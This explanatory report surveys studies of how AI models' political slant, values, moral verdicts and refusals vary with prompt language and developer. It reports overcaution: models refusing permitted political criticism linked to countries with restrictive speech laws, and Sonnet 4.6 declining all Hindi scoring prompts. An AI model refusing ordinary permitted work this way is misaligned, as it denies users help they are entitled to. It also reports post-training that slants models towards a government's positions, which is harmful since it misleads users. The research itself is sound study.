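The new percentages are not directly comparable with the old ones because the two studies handled refusals differently. In the original study, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. In the repeat, the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language. This removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the remaining questions may be less sensitive than those it refused. The change matters much less for GPT-5.5, which refused only 2.5% of the questions in the international audit, according to *Cross-National Audit*.

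Newer models also completed more of the memorised state phrases, but some of the increase could come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them longer answers than they allowed the older models.

One exception is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China than its English answer in only 59% of comparisons. The gap is small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* also compared the models with one another within each language and combined the results on a single scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Comparing a model's answers only between languages would miss a slant that is equally strong in both.

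### Prompt language and the maker's country

A better test varies both the language and the developer. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) did this with two American and two Chinese models. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined these with 100 writing tasks, such as drafting a letter to a boss, in three framings and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model. An automatic judge labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative about the issue, or as a refusal. The table combines the paper's "only" and "mostly" categories and gives percentages of all responses.

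| Model | Prompt language | China issues: positive | China issues: negative | US issues: positive | US issues: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 11.2 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chinese | 31.3 | 17.9 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | English | 11.9 | 39.7 | 20.9 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Chinese | 22.0 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | English | 16.1 | 34.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |
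| DeepSeek V3 | Chinese | 38.0 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3 | English | 12.8 | 27.1 | 13.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 3 | Chinese | 39.0 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 30.4 |

On China issues, the prompt language affected answers more than the country where the model was made. GPT-4o-mini was almost twice as likely to write something positive in Chinese as DeepSeek V3 was in English. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral in English and mostly supportive in Chinese.

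On US issues, the maker's country mattered more. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States, but the totals support the claim about the United States only for the Chinese models. The two American models became slightly more positive about US issues when prompted in Chinese.

To compare the two influences overall, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are:

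JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and D(P, M) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over the categories. The result is zero if the two sets are identical. Across all 60 issues, the average result was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends on the choice of issues.

### Training text or deliberate tuning?

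Chinese and American models differ in their pretraining text, their post-training and the laws their developers must obey. Lim and Röttger can't separate these differences, so they describe the effect of a model's origin without claiming to know which of them causes it.

Chinese developers have a legal reason to adjust their models on purpose. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, describes Chinese rules that require companies to filter content and penalise those that don't. It also reports that DeepSeek R1 avoids sensitive political questions in several languages, as do other models trained on its output. This suggests that much of the restriction is in the model itself, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's service. Waight and colleagues found R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese.

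Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) made this comparison for seven model families and found that six were close to neutral between countries after pretraining. Alibaba's Qwen is the clearest case. Its pretraining text was mainly Chinese, but its score for favouring China was −0.15 before post-training (not significantly different from zero) and +2.91 afterwards. In six of the seven families, the slant after post-training was towards the maker's country.

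*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found a similar result in Qwen2.5's internal activity. The researchers trained the pretrained model to match the post-trained model's internal activity on harmless text. Afterward, the two models' internal activity was similar on other subjects but differed on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure found no such difference in Llama 2. The method can't show whether Alibaba intended the difference in Qwen2.5 or it was a side effect of other training.

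These results can be reconciled with the Nature paper, though they seem to contradict it. The Llama 2 experiment shows that pretraining text can change a model's answers when post-training stays the same. The Qwen results show that a large amount of Chinese text doesn't necessarily make a model favour China before post-training. A pretrained model has learned to continue many kinds of text, from official news to criticism of the government, and post-training may determine which of these its answers resemble. *It's the humans, not the data* also finds that the prompt language amplifies the slant, so the pretraining text may still have an effect.

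Deliberate tuning probably doesn't explain the gap between languages in American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their models more favorable to the Chinese government only in Chinese. Post-training could still contribute by accident. If most of it is in English, it may make English answers more balanced and leave Chinese answers closer to the pretraining text. The Llama experiment fits this idea, since the effect was weaker after Chinese post-training. Testing it properly would require access to the companies' models from before post-training.

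American developers may also make their models too cautious about foreign speech laws. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, describes tests of ten models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The testers were in Australia, where the foreign laws didn't apply. Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned such laws in its reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. The two Gemini models probably share much of their pretraining text, so the difference between them more likely comes from post-training.

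A developer can reduce unwanted refusals by changing post-training, but copied state text is harder to remove because it is spread across many ordinary pages. State media are also usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models this way, but they expect some to try. A company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English first, but the state's text would still be in the model, and Chinese speakers would get whatever slant the English answers have.

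## Do assistants express different values in different languages?

People often ask assistants whether to take a new job, how to handle a quarrel with a friend, or what is wrong with their essay. These questions have no single right answer, so the reply depends on what the assistant prioritizes, such as encouraging the person or pointing out mistakes. Researchers have looked for differences between languages in real conversations and in tests that ask a model the same question in several languages. The results seem to conflict at first. In real conversations, Claude's replies were noticeably warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but in one test of moral questions, several assistants took nearly the same liberal positions in every language.

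### From conversations to four axes

The evidence from real conversations comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 anonymised conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat website. The sample is divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Anthropic included only conversations in which the user asked for something subjective, because a request such as converting miles into kilometres gives the assistant little opportunity to express values.

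In an earlier study, the company's researchers had collected 3,307 values from Claude's replies. They now grouped those with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. Claude then read each conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the assistant's replies. It also labelled the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Each conversation was now a row of 339 ones and zeros. Comparing 20 languages on each value separately would produce 6,780 figures, so the researchers used dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that look for labels that tend to occur together. Such methods usually give every label a weight and add up the weights of the labels that are present:

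position = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₃₉x₃₃₉

Each x is 1 if the value is present and 0 if not. The first set of weights spreads the conversations out as widely as possible, the second captures a different pattern, and so on. Suppose "encouragement" and "positive framing" had weights of +1, and "accuracy" and "rigour" had weights of −1. A reply that only encouraged the writer of an essay would score +1, one that only corrected a date would score −1, and one that did both would score 0. The real weights are less tidy, and on each axis most of the 339 values have weights near 0.

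The researchers kept four axes and named them after the values with the largest weights. The table gives some of those values and the languages in which Claude's replies leaned furthest each way.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
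| Warmth or rigour | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | intellectual honesty, humility | getting results, optimisation | Dutch | Indonesian |

People who write in different languages may also want different things. If Hindi speakers asked more often about their families and Russian speakers about their work, Claude's average reply would differ between the two languages even if it answered the same request the same way in both. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values, removing the part of each difference that these three things predict. The remaining differences are in how Claude responds to similar requests.

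According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and all varied equally, four axes would capture only about 1.2% (4 divided by 339), so the labels do form patterns. But the other 85% lies outside the axes. For example, Claude might emphasise respect for elders much more in one language than in another, and the axes could miss this if that value rarely appeared with others.

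### What changed with the language

English was at one end of three of the four axes, with the most caution and depth and, along with Russian, the most rigour. Arabic was at or near the opposite end of all three. These positions are relative to the average of all the conversations in the sample, so "most rigour" means only more than in the other languages, and replies in English can still be friendly.

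The labelling tool also generated a short description of how each value appeared. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, humour, and praise for the person's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged an assumption, corrected a detail or asked for evidence. In Dutch, it showed candour by admitting its mistakes.

In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and could come away with different ideas of how good it is. Suppose the plan assumes that sales will double every year. A reply in Hindi might praise the idea first and mention the sales forecast later as something to refine, while a reply in Russian might begin by asking where the forecast came from. Both replies contain the same criticism, but the Hindi reader may be more likely to go ahead. Anthropic has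 measured how replies differ between languages but not what users do after reading them.

For a sense of scale, Anthropic reports the differences between models in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual conversations are spread. On average, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If the conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. One reply would not be enough to tell the two models apart reliably, although a regular user might notice a difference after many. Anthropic calls the differences between models small compared with those between conversations.

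Changing the language has a different effect from changing the model. The models differed most on deference or caution (0.38) and on depth or brevity (0.37), and less on warmth or rigour (0.27). The languages differed most on warmth or rigour and on candour or execution, and least on the two axes that separated the models most. A user who switches from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 will mainly get more warnings and longer explanations, while one who switches from English to Hindi will mainly get a warmer tone. Anthropic's training may therefore control caution more evenly across languages than it controls warmth, though nobody has tested this.

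### How far to trust the measurement

Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so the margin of error for its average position due to chance should be only around 0.016 standard deviations. Consistent labelling errors are a much greater risk, because a larger sample wouldn't reduce them.

Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, to label the conversations. A labeller can misjudge warmth in a language where courtesies are routine. For example, Hindi speakers often add the respectful जी ("ji") to a person's name. If Sonnet 4.6 counted this as a sign of warmth, Hindi replies would get a higher warmth score even though a Hindi speaker would find them merely polite. Anthropic does list "polite language" as a feature of warmth in Hindi and Arabic. Politeness can't account for everything, though. Requests for evidence and corrections of detail are matters of content,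 so they should be easier to recognise in any language.

To look for this kind of error, Anthropic had 800 conversations translated into eight languages and compared the labels. A fair labeller should give a conversation the same labels in every language. The Decoder reports that the company couldn't fully rule out remaining bias. The check could also miss bias because a translated reply may keep the manners of the original. A reply translated from English into Hindi, for example, might lack the Hindi courtesies that could mislead the labeller. A better test would be to have native speakers rate replies that Claude originally wrote in their language.

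The controls are imperfect too. Claude supplied the labels for task, topic and user values, so any labeling mistakes carry over. Users may also differ in ways that no label recorded. Anthropic mentions that age, profession and region might affect Claude's replies. If Claude's users are mostly students in one language and mostly engineers in another, some of the difference attributed to language could come from their professions.

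Controlling for the user's values also changes what the study measures. If Hindi speakers write more warmly and Claude responds in kind, the control removes that part of Claude's warmth from the comparison. This makes sense for testing whether Claude treats similar users differently, but the replies people receive could differ between languages by more or less than the study reports.

Two of the axes pair values that can occur together. According to The Decoder, one conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution, whereas replies with more warmth tended to have less rigour, and those with more deference tended to have less caution. Indonesian replies, which lean towards execution, therefore aren't necessarily less candid than Dutch ones.

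Anthropic cites the match between its profiles and people's impressions of the models as evidence that the method works. Users had already described Opus 4.7 as hedging a lot, and the company had called Sonnet 4.6 warm when it launched. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, since some of the impressions came from Anthropic. Anthropic also describes Opus 4.7 as leaning most towards rigour, but in its own figures Opus 4.6 leans slightly further, at 0.10 compared with about 0.07 (inferred from the other two averages, since the three must sum to zero). Even a perfect match would support only the comparison between models. The equivalent check for languages would be to ask bilingual users whether Claude seems warmer in one of their languages.

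Anthropic doesn't know why Claude expresses different values in different languages. It suggests that Claude has more training text in some languages than in others, that the text in some languages may include more professional writing, and that Claude may be following different conversational customs. Anthropic also hasn't decided how much of this variation it wants.

### The same moral questions in six languages

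Experimenters can avoid differences between users by writing the questions themselves. The journalist Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, politics and morals. Some came directly from the survey, and others were requests for advice. She paid human translators to translate them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages, which produced 810 answers.

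She had expected larger differences. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, or that men make better leaders. In one question, a woman whose husband had hit her for the first time during an argument asked if it was her fault. In every language, all the models told her it wasn't and recommended a hotline or support organisation. Another question came from a parent who didn't "believe in" their son being gay. In every language, including Arabic, GPT-4o advised the parent to listen without judgement.

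These positions often differ from those of the language's speakers. When the models were willing to answer, they typically strongly agreed that people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, while only 12% of the people surveyed strongly agreed. Piper concludes that the models express secular Western liberal values whatever language they are asked in.

The clearest exception was a case in which a user wants to attend a demonstration against new labour laws, but the user's sister thinks it is dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user to reassure her. In Chinese it did this too, but it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going and suggested contacting representatives or joining a lawful petition. When asked in Chinese, GPT-4o readily gave advice on protesting, so the language can't be the only cause. Chinese developers have their own reasons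 to be cautious about political subjects, which may also have affected DeepSeek's answers. Piper also found that the models declined borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese.

Open questions produced more variation than agree-or-disagree questions. When GPT-4o was asked which qualities children should learn, one Chinese answer listed good manners first, followed by independence and hard work. In English, it listed tolerance and respect for others first, then independence and perseverance. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect when asked in Chinese, which counts against explaining the difference by Chinese culture. Piper warns against cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

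A simple calculation supports her warning. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers in any language. If it is asked three times in each of two languages, the chance that it always gives one answer in the first language and always gives the other in the second is 2 × ⅛ × ⅛, or about 3%. Piper's test allows 225 comparisons between English and another language (15 questions, three models and five languages). If all the answers were this random, about seven comparisons would show a complete difference between languages by chance. Most of her questions got much steadier answers, so the real number of chance differences should be lower, but three tries are too few to interpret a single odd result.

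Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when used in the chat window, worked out its answer in English before replying in the user's language, which might explain the uniform answers. She doesn't know whether the other models did the same, and she collected most of her answers through a different interface. English reasoning also can't explain the results for GPT-4o, which answers without writing out its reasoning first.

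### Scoring sensitive topics

A March 2026 test that used numerical scores instead of verdicts got a different result. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) scored various topics from 0 to 100 on how important and positive each is for society. The prompts were in four languages, and each model answered 20 times per topic in each language.

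In all four models, Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. The scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which doesn't fit a simple idea of national culture.

The standard deviation of a topic's scores across languages was typically 6 to 7 points for the two larger models and about 4 for the smaller ones. With so few models and topics, this difference could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 was unusual in that it scored nearly every topic between 60 and 70 in three of the languages but declined to answer in Hindi all 20 times. An average over the four models would hide this pattern.

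The wording of the question makes the scores hard to interpret. It combines importance and positivity in one score, although a topic can be important without being positive. "Society" is also ambiguous. A model might interpret the Arabic version as a question about Arab societies, where Islam has a larger role than in Britain or the United States. The score for Islam could then rise without any change in how the model values religion. Asking about the same named country in every language would distinguish a change in values from a change in the society being described.

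Even when a model's values really do shift with the language, they needn't move closer to those of the people who speak it. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with answers to the World Values Survey and a similar European survey. The judgements varied with the language, but the variation didn't reproduce the moral differences between countries. A model might therefore answer differently in Hindi than in English without its Hindi answer matching the views of most Hindi speakers.

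### Why the results can all be right

The three studies measured different parts of an answer. Suppose a model rates the acceptability of premarital sex at 75 in English and 62 in Arabic. A test that uses the scores will record a 13-point drop. But both scores are above the midpoint, so if the model had to say whether premarital sex is acceptable, it would probably say yes in both languages. Piper mostly asked for verdicts of this kind, and a small shift in the underlying judgement can't change a verdict unless the judgement was already borderline.

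Anthropic measured the manner of a reply, such as its warmth, which neither test recorded. Two replies can both tell a parent to accept a gay son, while one comforts the parent and the other challenges the parent's assumptions. Piper would count these as the same answer, but they would be far apart on Anthropic's axes. The axes could also miss a change of position, because two equally warm replies can give opposite advice.

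The two small tests come closest to conflicting on the parent's question. GPT-4o gave supportive advice in Arabic, yet homosexuality scored lower in Arabic in the 2026 test. Differences between the models or between the questions could explain this. A worried parent asks how to treat a particular person, and developers train assistants heavily to be supportive in such conversations. A request to rate homosexuality for its effect on society doesn't involve a particular person. Advice to a parent is also much closer to how people use assistants, so Piper's result is probably the better guide to what an Arabic-speaking parent would read, though her test was small and covered only one such question.

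The studies suggest that assistants keep the same position on many moral questions across widely used languages, but their tone and emphasis change. Only the finding about tone comes from a large sample, and it applies only to Claude. The finding about positions covers six major languages with billions of words of training text, so it may not hold for languages with much less, such as Yoruba or Amharic.

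Tone and position aren't always separate, though. DeepSeek helped the protester reassure the sister in both languages, and the only difference was that the Chinese answers also tried to stop the protester from going. To find out how often this happens, researchers could give one model the same requests for advice in 20 languages, repeat each request many times, and ask native speakers what each reply recommends and how strongly. They could then see whether the Hindi speaker with the business plan gets the same advice as the Russian speaker in kinder words, or is told to go ahead more often.

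## What causes the measured differences in values?

If a model answers a moral question one way in English and another way in Arabic, the difference could come from:

- the language of the question, which may bring up different associations from the training text
- the language in which the model writes its reasoning
- the translation, if a word such as "wrong" comes out milder or harsher
- the form of the answer, since "yes" can mean different things in different languages
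- chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Most tests change several possible causes at once. A tester who translates a questionnaire into Arabic also gets Arabic answer options and often Arabic reasoning. Several experiments from 2026 changed these separately, and they suggest that tests that change them together exaggerate some of the differences.

### Separating the question from the reasoning

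*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese. It might have read the Chinese story differently or reasoned differently in Chinese. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also combined English stories with Chinese reasoning and Chinese stories with English reasoning.

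The study used 847 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 from a Chinese test of moral judgement. The model had to decide whether the narrator was in the wrong. The table uses invented figures to show how the comparison works. Each figure is the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator.

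| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45 | 38 |
| Story in Chinese | 42 | 34 |

An ordinary test compares only the 45% with the 34% and finds a gap of 11 points. The other two figures help explain the gap. Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the percentage by 7 points for English stories and 8 points for Chinese ones, an average of 7.5. Switching the story to Chinese lowers it by 3 points when the reasoning is in English and 4 points when it is in Chinese, an average of 3.5. In this example, the reasoning language has about twice as much effect as the story language.

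Li and colleagues calculated both effects for each real model in this way:

reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

story effect = ½ ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

Y is the percentage of narrators blamed, and the brackets list the story language, then the reasoning language. The vertical bars remove the minus signs, so a model that becomes harsher counts the same as one that becomes milder.

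Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations. Two others did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and the last two don't write out their reasoning. On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning language shifted results by an average of 7.2 percentage points and the story language by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3. Li and colleagues describe this as about twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts, not variances. Effects varied greatly between models. The reasoning language moved Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, by more than 20 points, while neither language moved Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 3. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English.

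This twofold difference applies to overall percentages, not to individual verdicts. If a change of language makes a model condemn ten narrators it had excused and excuse ten it had condemned, twenty verdicts change but the percentage stays the same. When changed verdicts are counted instead, the language of the story and the language of the reasoning mattered about equally on the Reddit dilemmas, and the story's language mattered more for seven of the nine models on the Chinese dilemmas. This is probably because reasoning in Chinese mainly makes verdicts more lenient, while a story in Chinese makes some more lenient and others harsher. For someone asking about a single quarrel, the language of the question may therefore matter as much as the language of the reasoning.

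Some of the leniency may have little to do with values. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with milder verdicts. The instructions also described the model as "a native Chinese speaker", which may have led it to play a character. When the researchers asked for answers in Chinese that applied English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Some models, especially Chinese ones, didn't follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among the models that mostly followed it, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the story language on the Chinese dilemmas, down from 2.1 times.

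The models' priorities changed much less than their severity. The researchers rated how far each story involved care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and estimated how strongly each predicted a harsh verdict. The ranking of these six concerns hardly changed between the four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The results over nearly 1,900 dilemmas therefore point to much the same priorities with a higher threshold for blame. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the reasoning language brings out "genuinely different moral frameworks", which may be true of particular cases, such as the paternity test.

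### Translation and setting

Li and colleagues used language models to translate the stories, so faulty translations could have changed some verdicts. When they repeated the experiment with Google Translate, the reasoning language still had 2.3 times the effect of the story language on the Reddit dilemmas, so the choice of translator doesn't explain the main result. Any translator might still lose the tone of a slang-filled Reddit post, which would alter the measured effect of the story language more than that of the reasoning language.

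Human readers can also help check whether translation has changed a text's meaning. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries, machine-translated so that each was available in 14 languages. (This is Andrew Piper of McGill University, not the journalist who tested moral questions in six languages.) For each story in each language, three people wrote the moral. Readers of a translation agreed with one another about as much as readers of the original did, so the translations probably didn't distort the stories much. Few tests of models' values include such a check.

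An accurate translation can also suggest a different setting, as may have happened with the Arabic prompts in the test of sensitive topics. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a 2026 study of attitudes to mental health, varied the language and the setting separately. ChatGPT-4o rated how depressed a person was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. The person described was either a native Chinese speaker living in China or a native English speaker living in the United States.

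The average depression rating was 68.2 when the key message was in English and 66.7 when it was in Chinese. The rating was higher for people in China (68.6) than for people in the United States (66.3), so the lower rating in Chinese suggests that the wording did more than make the model imagine someone in China. The language had a larger effect on the advice. The likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, and the person's location made no significant difference.

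### When "yes" has two meanings

An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In Japanese, はい (*hai*, "yes") normally confirms the negative, meaning the speaker doesn't agree. German and French have words for contradicting a negative, *doch* and *si*. A test that counts every "yes" as agreement will misclassify some answers, possibly more in one language than in another.

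In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) measured how much this matters. They questioned eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, and collected 1.1 million replies. Some prompts asked for a free-form sentence, some for a sentence that began with "yes" or "no", and others for a letter that stood for a complete statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

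The researchers scored each yes/no reply twice, once with a fixed rule that read only the opening word and once with Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the whole sentence. The two scores differed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and on 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The models' judgements hardly changed when the question was negative. Across the stories, the whole-sentence scores for negative questions had a correlation of 0.94 with free answers, but only 0.67 with the opening-word scores for the same replies.

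These conventions vary within a language as well as between languages. After "Don't you think?" in English, the models used "yes" for agreement and "no" for disagreement 99% of the time. After "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", "yes" meant "I agree" or "I oppose" only about 22% of the time. When the question negated an adjective, as in "Wasn't it wrong?", "yes" and "no" meant what they would without the negation in 97% of English replies, 91% of French ones and 21% of Chinese ones. Even two models from the same company, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, followed different conventions for one negative question in Japanese.

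Plain questions avoid this ambiguity, but they have a bias of their own. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language. To measure this, Huang and colleagues asked each question in two opposite wordings:

judgement = (a + b) / 2

preference for "yes" = (a − b) / 2

Here *a* is the percentage of replies meaning "it was wrong" when the question is "Was it wrong?", and *b* is the same percentage when the question is "Was it right?". If *a* is 60 and *b* is 82, the judgement is 71% and the preference is −11 points, a lean towards "no" that matches the study's average. A tester who used "wrong" in English but a word closer to "right" in Korean could therefore find a gap of 22 points even if the judgement were the same in both languages.

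Biases were smaller with the lettered statements. The models preferred whichever statement came second (by 5 points on average) and the one that repeated the question's evaluative word (by 8 points). Swapping the statements cancels the order bias, but cancelling the wording bias requires asking the question in both wordings.

When the researchers judged free answers, a model's score for a story still differed between languages by an average of 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With lettered statements, the difference was 10 points, compared with 15 points between different models in the same language. Language may not account for all 7 points, because two ways of questioning the same model in the same language could also produce scores about 7 points apart.

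The experiment could miss two effects of language. The scores exclude replies that took no clear side, about 15% of the free answers. If a model avoids taking sides more often in one language, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Hindi in the test of sensitive topics, the scores won't reflect it. Five of the eight models also answered without written reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the reasoning language. Leniency caused by reasoning in Chinese could add to the 7 points.

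### Polyglot or multitude?

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested whether a model gives the same opinions in every language, as a polyglot usually does, or different ones, like a multitude of people who each speak one language. The researchers gave more than thirty models multiple-choice survey questions in eight European languages. Human translators prepared every version, and the researchers varied details such as the order of the answers and the symbols labelling them.

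On some questions, all the models gave the same answer, while on others a model's answers were split. Larger models with post-training were more consistent overall, but even the consistent ones gave language-specific answers to certain questions. Neither description therefore fits, and a tester can make the same model look like a polyglot or a multitude by choosing different questions. The near-uniform answers that the journalist Piper found in six languages may be partly due to her choice of questions. Labat and colleagues suggest studying whether training on preferences affects answers to some questions more than others. Developers might, for instance, train a model heavily on equality between men and women and hardly at all on how strict parents should be.

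Multiple-choice questions might hide differences that a model would express in its own words. The story morals offer some evidence against this. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini wrote morals that readers liked, but the morals varied less between languages than human ones and drew on a narrower set of values. The human differences were also small. On a scale where 1 means identical, morals by people using different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and the average for people using the same language was only 0.011 higher. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI text, which could exaggerate the contrast between human and AI morals, but their results held when they put the discarded ones back.

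### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have also given chatbots personality tests designed for people. A study in *Royal Society Open Science*, which the press covered in October 2026, used the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item questionnaire that measures five broad traits such as extraversion. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers in China gave it to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat in English and Chinese. They also tested Le Chat in French, and gave each chatbot each version 30 times.

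The profiles of several chatbots changed with the language. RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026) adds that these profiles didn't match ways of thinking in the countries where the chatbots were made. All five chatbots date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Repeating a test 30 times reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a misleading translation. Translation may not be the cause, though. Bilingual people also score differently in their two languages, and the British Psychological Society reports that the psychologists who studied this ruled out translation. They suggest that each language reminds people of the culture they associate with it.

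The same explanation may not apply to the chatbots' scores, because the scores may not measure personality at all. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues) tested 25 open models and found that their scores were unstable. A higher score for agreeableness in Chinese is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will treat Chinese speakers more kindly. Comparing its advice in both languages would be a more direct test.

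### What a sound test has to control

The best-supported difference is that models tend to judge personal quarrels more leniently when they reason in Chinese. This difference persisted with another translator, but the length of the reasoning may explain part of it, and nobody knows whether reasoning in Arabic or Hindi has the same effect. Differences between languages in the answers to particular survey questions also seem real, because they appeared with careful translation and varied answer formats. Yes/no scores are the least reliable, especially if the questions contain a negative. None of these experiments tested the warmer tone that Anthropic found in Claude's Hindi replies.

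A sound test would use at least two translations of each question, each checked by native speakers. It would avoid negatively phrased questions, use opposite wordings in equal numbers and name the relevant country. The models would answer in their own words, and native speakers would check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions in every language. The tester would count refusals and undecided answers separately from other answers. The tester would set the reasoning language separately and check that the model had used it.

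The test also needs a baseline from within one language. If rewording a story in English changes 10% of a model's verdicts and translating it into Arabic changes 12%, the difference is only weak evidence that Arabic itself affects the verdicts.

With 100 stories, two translations, two wordings, two reasoning languages and five repetitions, such a test requires 4,000 replies from each model in each language. That is feasible, since Huang and colleagues collected about 23,000 on average.

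## How do refusals differ between languages?

Tests of values usually exclude refusals, but a refusal can matter more to a user than the tone of an answer. If an assistant tells an English speaker the daily limit for paracetamol but refuses to answer the same question in Hindi, the Hindi speaker loses information that could prevent an overdose. If it refuses to write a fraudulent email in English but writes one in Telugu, people who read Telugu become easier to defraud. Researchers have found both kinds of error, but the rates they report depend heavily on what they count as a safe answer.

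### What the rates measure

Testers mostly use three measures: the refusal rate on harmful requests, the over-refusal rate on harmless ones, and the rate of acceptable answers, which is the share of all answers, including refusals, that meet the test's safety criteria.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of two languages. The counts below are invented.

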